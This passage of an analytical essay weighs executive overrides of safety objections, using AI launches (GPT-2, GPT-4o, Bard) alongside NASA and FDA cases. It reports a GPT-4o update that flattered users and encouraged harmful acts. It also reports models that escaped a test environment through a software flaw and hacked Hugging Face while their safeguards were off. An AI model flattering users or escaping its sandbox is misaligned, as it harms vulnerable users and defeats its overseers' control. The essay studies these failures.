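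The extra blame tends to shrink when people compare a lucky case with an unlucky one. *Moral luck in investment contexts* reports a study by Kneer and Machery in which most people who saw both cases rated them as morally equal, while the outcome swayed people who saw only one. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* found experimentally that comparing cases halved the outcome's effect on blame, though the outcome still affected how much punishment people recommended.

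*Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* discusses hindsight bias as one possible explanation for why people assign more blame when the outcome is bad. Once a negligent driver has hit a child, the accident seems to have been likely all along, so the driver seems less unlucky and more at fault. If hindsight bias causes the extra blame, that blame rests on a mistake about probability. Surveys can't establish what anyone deserves, but they weaken the argument that unequal blame must be right because it feels right. If the two executives were both careless, they therefore deserve equal blame, even though one executive's customers kept their files.

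### Blame, liability and learning

The result matters more when the question is who should pay. Customers who lose their files suffer the same loss whether the override was wise or reckless, and a company that launched for its own profit has little justification for leaving them to bear it. Making the company pay also improves its decisions, because if it must compensate everyone it harms, it has to include their losses when it works out the break-even probability. This works only up to the amount the company can pay, so it does little to discourage companies from risking a catastrophe.

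A court doesn't have to judge anyone's reasoning under a rule that makes developers pay for harm regardless of fault, but it does under a negligence rule, which brings back the problem of outcome bias. *Outcome information and the evaluation of auditor performance* (2002) notes earlier findings that jurors judge an auditor's work differently when they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey nevertheless defend punishing worse consequences more harshly as a general rule, because courts usually struggle to discover what a person knew and severe damage is a clue to negligence. They add that applying the rule even when a court does know what the person knew may set a clearer precedent. Setting a clearer precedent may be a good reason to fine a company, but it is a poor reason to judge its executive incompetent.

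A company that wants to learn from an outcome should use it to revise its estimate of the risk and investigate what caused the damage. It can do this without finding anyone at fault, though investigators may find it hard to separate learning from assigning blame. *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people investigate patient-safety incidents, found that participants held staff more responsible when the patient suffered worse harm, even though they rated incidents at every level of severity about 4 out of 5 for avoidability. An AI company that lets the size of an accident decide how closely it examines the executive could make the same error, and focus its inquiry on a person when the problem was that nobody had thought to run a particular test.

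## AI launches that followed internal warnings

An executive who wants to overrule an objection can point to earlier launches that went fine despite similar warnings. The full argument has six steps:

1. Someone inside the company predicted that a launch would cause a particular harm.
2. The company launched without meeting the objection.
3. The harm did not occur.
4. Someone would have noticed if it had.
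5. So the objection was a false alarm.
6. So similar objections deserve less weight.

The fifth step follows from the first four, but it doesn't mean that the objector was wrong to object. In the worked case, most of the evaluator's justified objections were false alarms too. The sixth step therefore needs more than one example. The best-known examples rarely reach it, because one of the first four steps turns out to be false or impossible to check.

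### GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but released only a small version because it feared malicious use. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, defended the decision, warning that one person could use the full model to flood a website with thousands of different comments that seemed to come from ordinary people, or to produce fake news cheaply.

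OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model about nine months after the first announcement. The August findings were mostly discouraging. OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its research partners at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers considered the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the machine-written samples. OpenAI wrote that this research made it more cautious. Software for detecting machine-written text was right less than about 96% of the time, and OpenAI thought it would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

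When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

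Critics treat the episode as a false alarm or a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the warning brought the company massive attention, that two students matched GPT-2's performance a few months later, and that the model looks very weak today. OpenAI itself moved towards the critics' view in a 2025 post about safety, in which, according to Fortune (2025), it in effect argued that its worries about misuse had been overblown. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history.

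With GPT-2, OpenAI acted on its own concern, studied the problem for nine months and then decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Whoever is right about the danger, this is not an example of a successful override, because the executive's argument requires a company that launched without addressing the objection.

The GPT-2 case could still be evidence that the fear was mistaken. The students' replica is better evidence for this than the final release, because it gave other people a similar model while OpenAI was still withholding its own. If that did no visible damage, a full release in February might have been harmless too. But people who run fake accounts try to hide them, and the tools for finding machine-written text were poor. Suppose one post in 100 on a website is machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of these posts but wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. Out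 of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. An investigator with such a tool would struggle to tell whether misuse was rare or common.

A better criticism, which doesn't depend on how things turned out, is that holding GPT-2 back could prevent only a small share of the harm. Zelikman predicted at the time that someone would put a comparable model online within months, and he admitted that governments and large companies, which could gain most from misusing one, could build their own. The small share makes the break-even probability high. But the delay probably did little harm. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay regretted the applications and start-ups that people could not build on the full model, but they could use the smaller versions. Zelikman also thought the holdback was useful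 practice for more dangerous models, a benefit that doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. OpenAI may still have been overcautious.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which required tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In a Washington Post report two months later, carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees.

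The staff expected the model to pass, but they were upset that the company treated its own procedure as an afterthought. They were making what the first section calls an evidence objection and a rule objection. Because they were not predicting harm, the executive's argument fails at its first step.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some audio and video features for further work. A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that in April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. He thought one week had been enough to finish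 the tests, but conceded that it was not the best way to do them and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

The fallback plan answers part of the complaint well, because a bad result could still have changed what OpenAI launched. But the plan could work only if the team and the Safety Advisory Group could recognise a bad result in the time they had, and the team had warned the group that its time would be short.

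OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published three months after the launch, seemed not to bear out the complaint. It rated the model low in three categories of catastrophic risk and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy models rated medium or below. OpenAI also reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT‑4o from early March to late June, so the disputed week was only part of the testing. However, the earliest of these testers used unfinished versions of the model, and the last six weeks of the outside testing came after the launch.

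The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers told TIME that the company had tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months, and that before the launch it had replaced the chatbot's rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with a rule not to leave them. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of a 24-year-old woman, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman "personally overruled his safety team". According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the alleged motive was to launch a day before an event at which Google planned to present its Gemini model. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in California and another from the state of Florida.

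These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death, attributing it in whole or in part to his misuse of ChatGPT (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). The Carrier complaint adds little independent evidence about the shortened testing because it repeats the remark about the launch party that first appeared in the Post.

A court finding that GPT-4o harmed these users would not show that the employees who complained in May 2024 were right about the tests. More time to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons would probably not have revealed how the chatbot treats a distressed teenager over several months. OpenAI also changed the model, making five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the first year, by its own count. The plaintiffs' argument is much stronger if the company gave up months of broader safety testing, as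 they allege, than if it only rushed the catastrophic-risk tests that the Post described.

The lawsuits weaken the executive's fourth step, that someone would have noticed the harm. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI checked a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. That figure doesn't show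 that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. But OpenAI could not have inferred from its records in 2024 or early 2025 that the launch had been harmless, because it had not looked for these signs.

### Google's Bard

Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is a clearer case of an override. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on 18 current and former employees and internal documents, describes how one employee who tried Bard wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another said that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In a February message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

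The next month, according to people familiar with the matter, the head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled members of her team who had concluded in an evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

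Those leaders overruled the reviewers if the analysis they received included the conclusion that Bard was not ready. If it only listed risks, that conclusion was left out before the analysis reached them, and they may never have known that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Gennai's statement is compatible with either case.

Google had some respectable reasons to launch Bard. A limited launch exposes fewer people. ChatGPT already offered the public a similar tool with similar faults, so withholding Bard would have prevented only part of the harm, and some people at Google believed Bard was safer than its competitors. Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* reports that Gennai also argued that preview products like Bard did not normally go through every step of review, though an anonymous source at Google flatly rejected this. Employees told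 Bloomberg that leaders had also decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. This was a weaker reason, because calling Bard an experiment would not protect a diver who followed its advice.

Nobody appears to have traced a plane crash or a diving death to Bard, but this is weak evidence that the testers were wrong. Very few people ask a chatbot how to land a plane, so crashes would be rare even if every answer were dangerous, and an injured diver might never mention where the advice came from. Google also says it strengthened the guardrails. If the stronger guardrails corrected the dangerous answers, Google had met part of the objection before launching, and the public used a safer version than the one the testers had warned about.

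### Why clean successes are hard to find

A convincing example of a successful override would need an objector who predicted a specific harm, a company that launched without addressing the objection, and a reliable way to detect the harm. The launches of GPT-2, GPT-4o and Bard each lack at least one of these. Better examples probably exist inside companies, but few people have a reason to publish them. An executive who correctly overruled an objection would have to admit that staff had thought the product dangerous, and lawyers would quote that admission if the product later hurt someone. An objector gains nothing by leaking a warning about harm that never happened. Confidentiality agreements discourage both disclosures. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let workers warn regulators and the public despite such agreements.

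The public record can make overrides look far more dangerous than they are. Suppose companies overrule 100 internal safety objections, and 14 of those decisions end in serious harm. If outsiders hear about 7 of those 14 and only 2 of the other 86, 78% of the overrides they know of ended in serious harm, although the true share is 14%.

Conflict within a company can bring an override to light, as harm can. Reporters learned about the Bard and GPT-4o disputes within months, before anyone had linked either product to a death. Each dispute was part of a wider quarrel in which ethics or safety staff felt that their employer had pushed them aside. The press is much less likely to learn of an override when colleagues get on well and the objector accepts the decision after a fair hearing. The known cases may therefore make both the reasoning behind overrides and their results look worse than they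 usually are.

An executive sees the uneventful launches that outsiders miss, and may honestly remember many objections that came to nothing. That experience is some evidence, but settling even a tenfold disagreement about risk can take dozens of launches that resemble the new one and cause no harm. If the fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated, that is a reason to be more sceptical of the next warning that a text generator will fill the internet with propaganda. But it is almost no evidence about whether an agent will leave its test environment, because that danger has a different source and different people measure it with different tests.

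### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

When an override is known because it ended badly, it is hard to work out what the decision-makers could have known at the time. OpenAI has described one such override in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives the example of a user who reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot praised the user for speaking the truth. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

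Before the launch, the company had four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Whether it could have revealed the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality | Generally good | No, because none of them measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Among the best of the candidate versions | Hardly, because they mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
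| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day | No, because people may like being flattered |
| Experts who talked with the model | Some said it felt slightly off | Yes, though their comments may have been vague |

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold its April 2025 GPT-4o update when the only evidence against it was expert testers' subjective impressions. OpenAI launched the update because users who tried it had responded well, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

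Accounts differ on how specific the experts' complaint was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some experts were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. They also report, citing three employees, that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the objection may have been weakened before it reached whoever approved the launch. Georgetown Law lists who approved it among the questions that OpenAI has not answered.

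OpenAI's decision to release the update was arguably reasonable. Almost any change to a chatbot's personality will make someone uneasy, and a company that withheld every update for that reason would release very few. OpenAI relied on tests that had worked for earlier updates. It could also reverse a mistake quickly, and it did so within days. OpenAI admitted its error after a week of public ridicule, so outcome bias may have influenced how it judged its own decision.

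The case against the decision is stronger, because the favourable evidence did not address the experts' concern. Suppose that 60% of ordinary improvements do well in an A/B test, as do 80% of updates that flatter users more. A good result then raises the odds that the new version is a flatterer by a factor of 1.33. OpenAI used users' approval to overrule a worry about a model that sought approval too eagerly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's account, the software developer Willison (2025) also considers this the biggest mistake.

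The people in charge could have seen the problem at the time. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. The update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study did not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it was a reason to be wary of treating more frequent use as a sign of success.

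Instead of launching immediately or cancelling, OpenAI could also have waited a few days and tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions, one of them Anthropic's. These might have missed this particular kind of flattery, but OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it would have lost little by a short delay. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and restoring the old version could not undo the harm to anyone who had stopped taking medication in the meantime.

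On this evidence, OpenAI made a poor decision, even if nobody had complained, because it had no test for sycophancy before the launch. If the experts said only that the tone was odd, the main mistake was not asking them what they meant. If they named sycophancy, as the Times's sources say, OpenAI overruled a specific warning using evidence that could not contradict it.

A launch that draws little criticism can still be flawed. The version that OpenAI restored came out in late March and caused no comparable outcry. A month later, after the April update failed, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version. The April update's flattery was so absurd that users posted examples of it, but milder flattery is harder to notice.

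The April decision was not to blame for everything that followed, though. The flawed update was in use for only a few days, and Raine had begun talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking about training chatbots to keep people coming back, and her own tests, which found disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide, dated from about 2020. Her warning therefore applies to OpenAI's whole approach to engagement and doesn't show that anyone foresaw what this update would do.

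OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This partly corrects the error, because testers' impressions were the only kind of evidence that had correctly indicated a problem. But blocking a launch over every vague impression would also stop harmless updates, so OpenAI still needs to find out what its testers have noticed.

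### The monitoring warnings at OpenAI

The last case concerns a test rather than a launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had not yet launched the most capable of them. On September 29, the New York Times reported, in an article carried by DT Next, that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

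OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving security, and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

As the Times describes their reply, the executives addressed only the drawbacks of delay. They did not claim that the monitoring was adequate, that an escape was unlikely, or that one would do little damage. The Times paraphrased the reply, and the full emails may contain a better answer. A company's need to know what its models can do can also be a good safety reason to hurry tests of this kind. But the executives cited the release date, and the employees were complaining about monitoring, which OpenAI could have improved without abandoning the tests.

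On the day the Times published its report, the critic Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that OpenAI's management should be replaced. But he already knew about the breach, and two emails that stand out now may have reached the executives among many other warnings. Readers also know about these emails only because the breach gave reporters a reason to look for them. Still, the Times's sources said that staff had raised concerns about the testing for months, including the lack of monitoring. They said the company dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly each time, which would be harder to excuse than missing a single warning.

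Better monitoring alone might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI did notice that something was wrong. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone describe the most important one in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. By May 26, the models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, and an internal team had seen this happen. So at least part of the failure was in how OpenAI responded. The models also lacked the automatic systems that review and block risky actions, and installing those would have been an obvious way to address the employees' objection.

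OpenAI wrote in its August report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That is a fair defence for a signal whose meaning became clear only later, but the meaning of the May discovery was clear at the time. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards because it assumed the models would stay inside a sealed environment. Once a team had seen them reach the internet, OpenAI knew the environment was not sealed. Unless it had good reason to think it had closed the gap, it should have restored the safeguards or stopped the tests, whether or not the models ever attacked anyone.

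## Recorded overrides in spaceflight and drug approval

Outsiders learned about most of the AI disputes from leaks, lawsuits or a company's own account of its mistake. NASA and the FDA have sometimes recorded an override before anyone knew how it would turn out, along with the objectors' names and the decision-maker's reasons. Later readers can check what the decision-maker knew and whether the reasons answered the objection, though the record may not show who was right about the risk.

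### The shuttle launch that NASA's safety chief opposed

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. On the next mission, in July 2005, a one-pound piece came off another part of the tank. NASA removed that part, which left the ice-frost ramps as the most dangerous remaining foam. These were foam blocks around the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank, and kept ice from forming there before launch. Engineers tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one. Managers decided to keep the old ramps for the next mission, STS-121, which they planned to launch on July 1, 2006.

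NASA formally rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from them would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). NASA planned only about 17 more flights. The shuttle had never before flown with a system in the "unacceptable risk" category.

Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* quotes a safety panel at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that disputed the tank builder's analysis. The builder, Lockheed Martin, had compared past foam losses with a limit of 0.08 pounds. The panel replied that this figure described what the manufacturing process could achieve, and that the safe limit was probably nearer 0.004 pounds. A tank could therefore meet every requirement and still lose enough foam to destroy a shuttle. The panel also reported a forecast that the ramps would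 lose foam four times during the launch.

Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go". Everyone who signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness was supposed to agree to the launch. Both men crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote their own, according to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006). Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle," and added that he would not appeal because the crew of a damaged shuttle could take refuge on the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote that he was "no go" because of the ramps but accepted the administrator's decision and concurred with proceeding.

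O'Connor later explained why he had written two statements that seemed to conflict. He thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable, and that the shuttle programme should not accept it on its own authority but the head of the agency could.

Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch. *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* (Kelly, 2006) quotes his reasons. He argued that falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the astronauts would have time to choose between repairing the damage, waiting on the station and asking Russia for help. Griffin admitted that he was risking the programme, because he would not want to continue it after another major accident. He accepted that risk because the shuttle would retire in 2010 and NASA needed the remaining flights to finish the station. According to Harwood, he also thought the engineers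 had rated the danger from the ramps too high.

Griffin's argument about the crew did not depend on that last opinion, because the astronauts could shelter on the space station even if the engineers were right about the foam. He therefore overruled the objection only as it concerned the shuttle. O'Connor and Scolese described the dispute similarly in a joint statement published by NASA (2006), saying that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying but that the foam did not threaten the crew's safe return.

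One weakness of the refuge plan was that Atlantis, the shuttle NASA was preparing for a rescue, would have the same ramps on its tank. If foam damaged Discovery badly enough to strand its crew, NASA would have new evidence that the ramps were dangerous just when it needed to launch another shuttle with them. O'Connor agreed that this would be a hard decision, but he thought a second launch would be easier to justify if the foam on the first had behaved as the engineers expected.

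Discovery lifted off on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. Cameras recorded pieces of foam coming off the tank, but none did serious damage. Charles Camarda, an astronaut on the previous shuttle mission, considers the flight a near miss. He writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) that foam from the ramps only just missed the left wing.

Discovery's safe return does little to show whether O'Connor and Scolese were right about the ramps. Camarda says NASA's simulations before the flight had put the danger from the ramps at about 1 in 100, which roughly fits the official rating. If that figure was correct, Discovery had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, and a run of 17 flights had an 84% chance. Losing the shuttle would not have proved Griffin wrong either, provided the crew had reached the station and returned home, because he had openly accepted that risk.

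The documents are good evidence that Griffin understood the objection and had a reason for overruling it that did not depend on luck. They are weaker evidence of how much risk he thought he was taking, since he disputed the engineers' rating without offering a figure of his own. The forecast of four foam losses could be checked against the film of the launch. But a correct count would only have shown how often foam came off, and the dispute was also about whether a piece would hit something vital.

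### Artemis II and the damaged heat shield

When NASA's uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon in December 2022, at the end of Artemis I, chunks of its heat shield were missing. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly as the capsule enters the atmosphere. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that NASA traced the damage to gas that built up inside the Avcoat because too little could escape. Orion had made a "skip" entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising again and then descending. NASA concluded that this had allowed the pressure to build. It also said a crew would have survived.

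The capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon, already had its heat shield, and no part of that shield let gas through. In this respect it was worse than the Artemis I shield, where about 6% of the material had let gas through and had not cracked. Replacing the new shield would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months, according to Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026). NASA decided to keep it and change the path home. Orion would descend more steeply, with only a slight rise instead of the full skip, and spend less time in the conditions that had cracked the Avcoat.

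Griffin's strongest argument did not apply here, because the crew would have no refuge once the capsule began its descent. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* points out that the heat shield had no backup. A composite layer underneath had briefly survived similar heat in tests, but NASA had not designed it as a backup and did not plan to rely on it. The decision therefore depended much more on whether NASA had correctly explained the damage.

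Camarda thought it had not. He had spent two decades as a NASA research scientist before becoming an astronaut, but he left the agency in 2019, so his objection was no longer internal. He argued that NASA's main computer model, the Crack Indication Tool, could estimate when a crack might start but not how it would grow or when a chunk would break off. Engineers had calibrated the tool on samples four to six inches wide, but the shield was 16.5 feet across. About 40% to 45% of the medium and large chunks had come off Artemis I during its first dip into the atmosphere, so he made a prediction that the flight could test, writing that changing the path "would do little to prevent spallation" (the breaking off of chunks).

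Some people inside NASA had also dissented, though much of the public evidence comes from Camarda. He writes that engineers at the Johnson Space Center filed a dissenting opinion when NASA replaced an earlier honeycomb design with blocks, and that managers dismissed it. He also says that a member of the independent team reviewing the Artemis I damage said early on that he would not fly on Artemis II, but later changed his mind. By Camarda's account, the team's leader had told members that their report would contain no dissenting opinions. NASA redacted almost all of that report, so outsiders cannot check what the member's doubts were or why he changed his mind.

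On January 8, 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a three-hour meeting about the shield. Isaacman said he wanted to gauge dissenting opinions and that the meeting had "only reaffirmed" his confidence. Camarda, who attended, says he was not allowed to present his case and that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final. If so, Isaacman set up the meeting so that the dissent he heard about could hardly change the decision. Two reporters attended, but NASA turned down CNN's request to attend.

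The meeting did change the mind of Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, who had serious doubts until engineers there showed him their analysis. He accepted that the Crack Indication Tool could not predict how cracks grow. But its results matched laboratory tests, and it had correctly reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. Camarda suggests that reviewers come to accept the official view because they hear a great deal of evidence for it and little against it. The laboratory tests were better evidence than the match with Artemis I, because engineers who already know how a flight turned out can adjust a model until it fits.

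NASA said that its mission managers decided unanimously to launch. Someone judging that decision later can learn less from a unanimous vote than from the two crossed-out sentences on the shuttle certificate. Unanimity could mean that every doubt had been answered well, or that people with doubts had stopped expressing them.

### Why nine marks on a shield say more than a safe landing

Orion splashed down safely on April 10. That day Fortune (2026) described the plan under the heading "It paid off". Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* later said the agency's bet appeared to have paid off.

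But the leading critics also expected a safe landing. Camarda told Wattles that the crew would probably return safely, and that he feared NASA would take this as proof that it made decisions well. Olivas, who disagreed with him about the launch, shared that worry. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, the heat-shield engineer Ed Pope put the chance of the shield failing at between one in five and one in 50, which implies an 80% to 98% chance of a safe landing. Even if NASA's supporters had been certain of success, a safe landing would have raised the odds that they, rather than Pope, were right by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.25.

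The condition of the shield is much better evidence. In its first assessment, in April, NASA (2026) reported much less damage than on Artemis I and said the shield had behaved as ground tests suggested. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed in a fuller review that it had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that engineers counted nine spots where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

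| Claim before the landing | Who made it | What the flight showed |
|---|---|---|
| The crew will probably return safely | NASA, Olivas, Camarda and Pope | Correct, but both sides expected it |
| The new path will let the Avcoat erode normally | NASA | Largely correct, with nine spots of char loss |
| The shield will still crack | Olivas | Correct, though NASA reports about a tenth as much cracking |
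| Changing the path will do little to stop chunks breaking off | Camarda | Apparently wrong |
| The Crack Indication Tool cannot predict how cracks grow | Camarda, with Olivas agreeing | Not tested |

If the new path had prevented only the losses that came after the first dip, Camarda's percentages would imply 41 to 46 spots, but NASA found nine. The comparison is rough, because he was counting medium and large chunks, and the new path changed the first dip as well as removing the skip. But the shield was no better at releasing gas than the one on Artemis I, so a better shield cannot explain the improvement. If engineers are wrong about why the shield cracks, the capsule can still survive because the shield has material to spare, but they are much less likely to cut the damage by nine-tenths.

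The result still comes from only one flight, and NASA's own engineers analysed it. Before the launch, NASA publicly predicted normal erosion but did not say how many spots to expect, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the result matched its forecast. OKdiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) describes a technical paper on the flight that a NASA researcher and 28 co-authors presented in September. In October engineers were still X-raying the shield and testing samples.

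The good result does not answer all of the criticism. Shortly before the landing, Pope argued in Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry* that a new reentry path did not fix the flaws in the shield, and that NASA's decision to use a different shield on Artemis III amounted to admitting a known risk. He was right that NASA knew of a risk, but the new path could make one flight safe enough even if a better shield was the proper long-term fix.

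Camarda's complaint about the 2019 tests is harder to settle. He found a figure in the review team's report showing that Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces in a laboratory test three years before Artemis I. When he raised it at the January meeting, NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, replied that hindsight is 20/20. Camarda answered that a good research engineer would have investigated the result at the time. Either could be right, and the condition of the shield in 2026 cannot show which. Someone would have to review the other 2019 test results and judge how unusual this one seemed before anyone had seen a damaged capsule.

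### Eteplirsen and the reviewers' appeal

When FDA officials overrule their reviewers, the dispute is often about whether a drug works. In September 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the agency's drug centre, approved Sarepta's drug eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy against the advice of her reviewers. The disease gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, because the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Most patients die young. Eteplirsen helps some patients make a little dystrophin.

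Woodcock used accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on an indirect measure, such as the level of a protein, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In 12 boys who took eteplirsen for 48 weeks, dystrophin rose from an average of 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. Woodcock judged that even this small rise was reasonably likely to help. Ellis Unger, a senior official who sided with the reviewers, thought it was much too small and appealed within the agency, calling the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". The commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand, and the FDA published the memoranda from both sides.

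They show that Woodcock had considered and answered the objection. According to the appeal board's report, she had also given a weaker reason, that Sarepta needed money to continue developing eteplirsen and similar drugs. That might matter to future patients, but it is not evidence that the drug works. Because the board recorded this argument, a reader can set it aside and judge whether her scientific argument is enough without it.

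That was a reasonable kind of argument. Work by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat on drug approval suggests that regulators should accept weaker evidence when a disease is severe and has few treatments. Unger could agree with that and still object, because he thought the evidence fell short of even the lower legal standard for accelerated approval.

The FDA tried to settle the question by requiring Sarepta to complete another trial by 2021, but the trial ran years late. Meanwhile, patients took the drug without anyone learning whether Woodcock or Unger was right. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018, which supports Unger, though they were judging similarly limited evidence. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a trial of two related drugs had missed its main goal, which it blamed partly on pandemic disruption. The FDA had approved both drugs because they raised dystrophin,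 so the result weakens Woodcock's assumption that a small rise is likely to help, though the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

### Elevidys before and after its main trial

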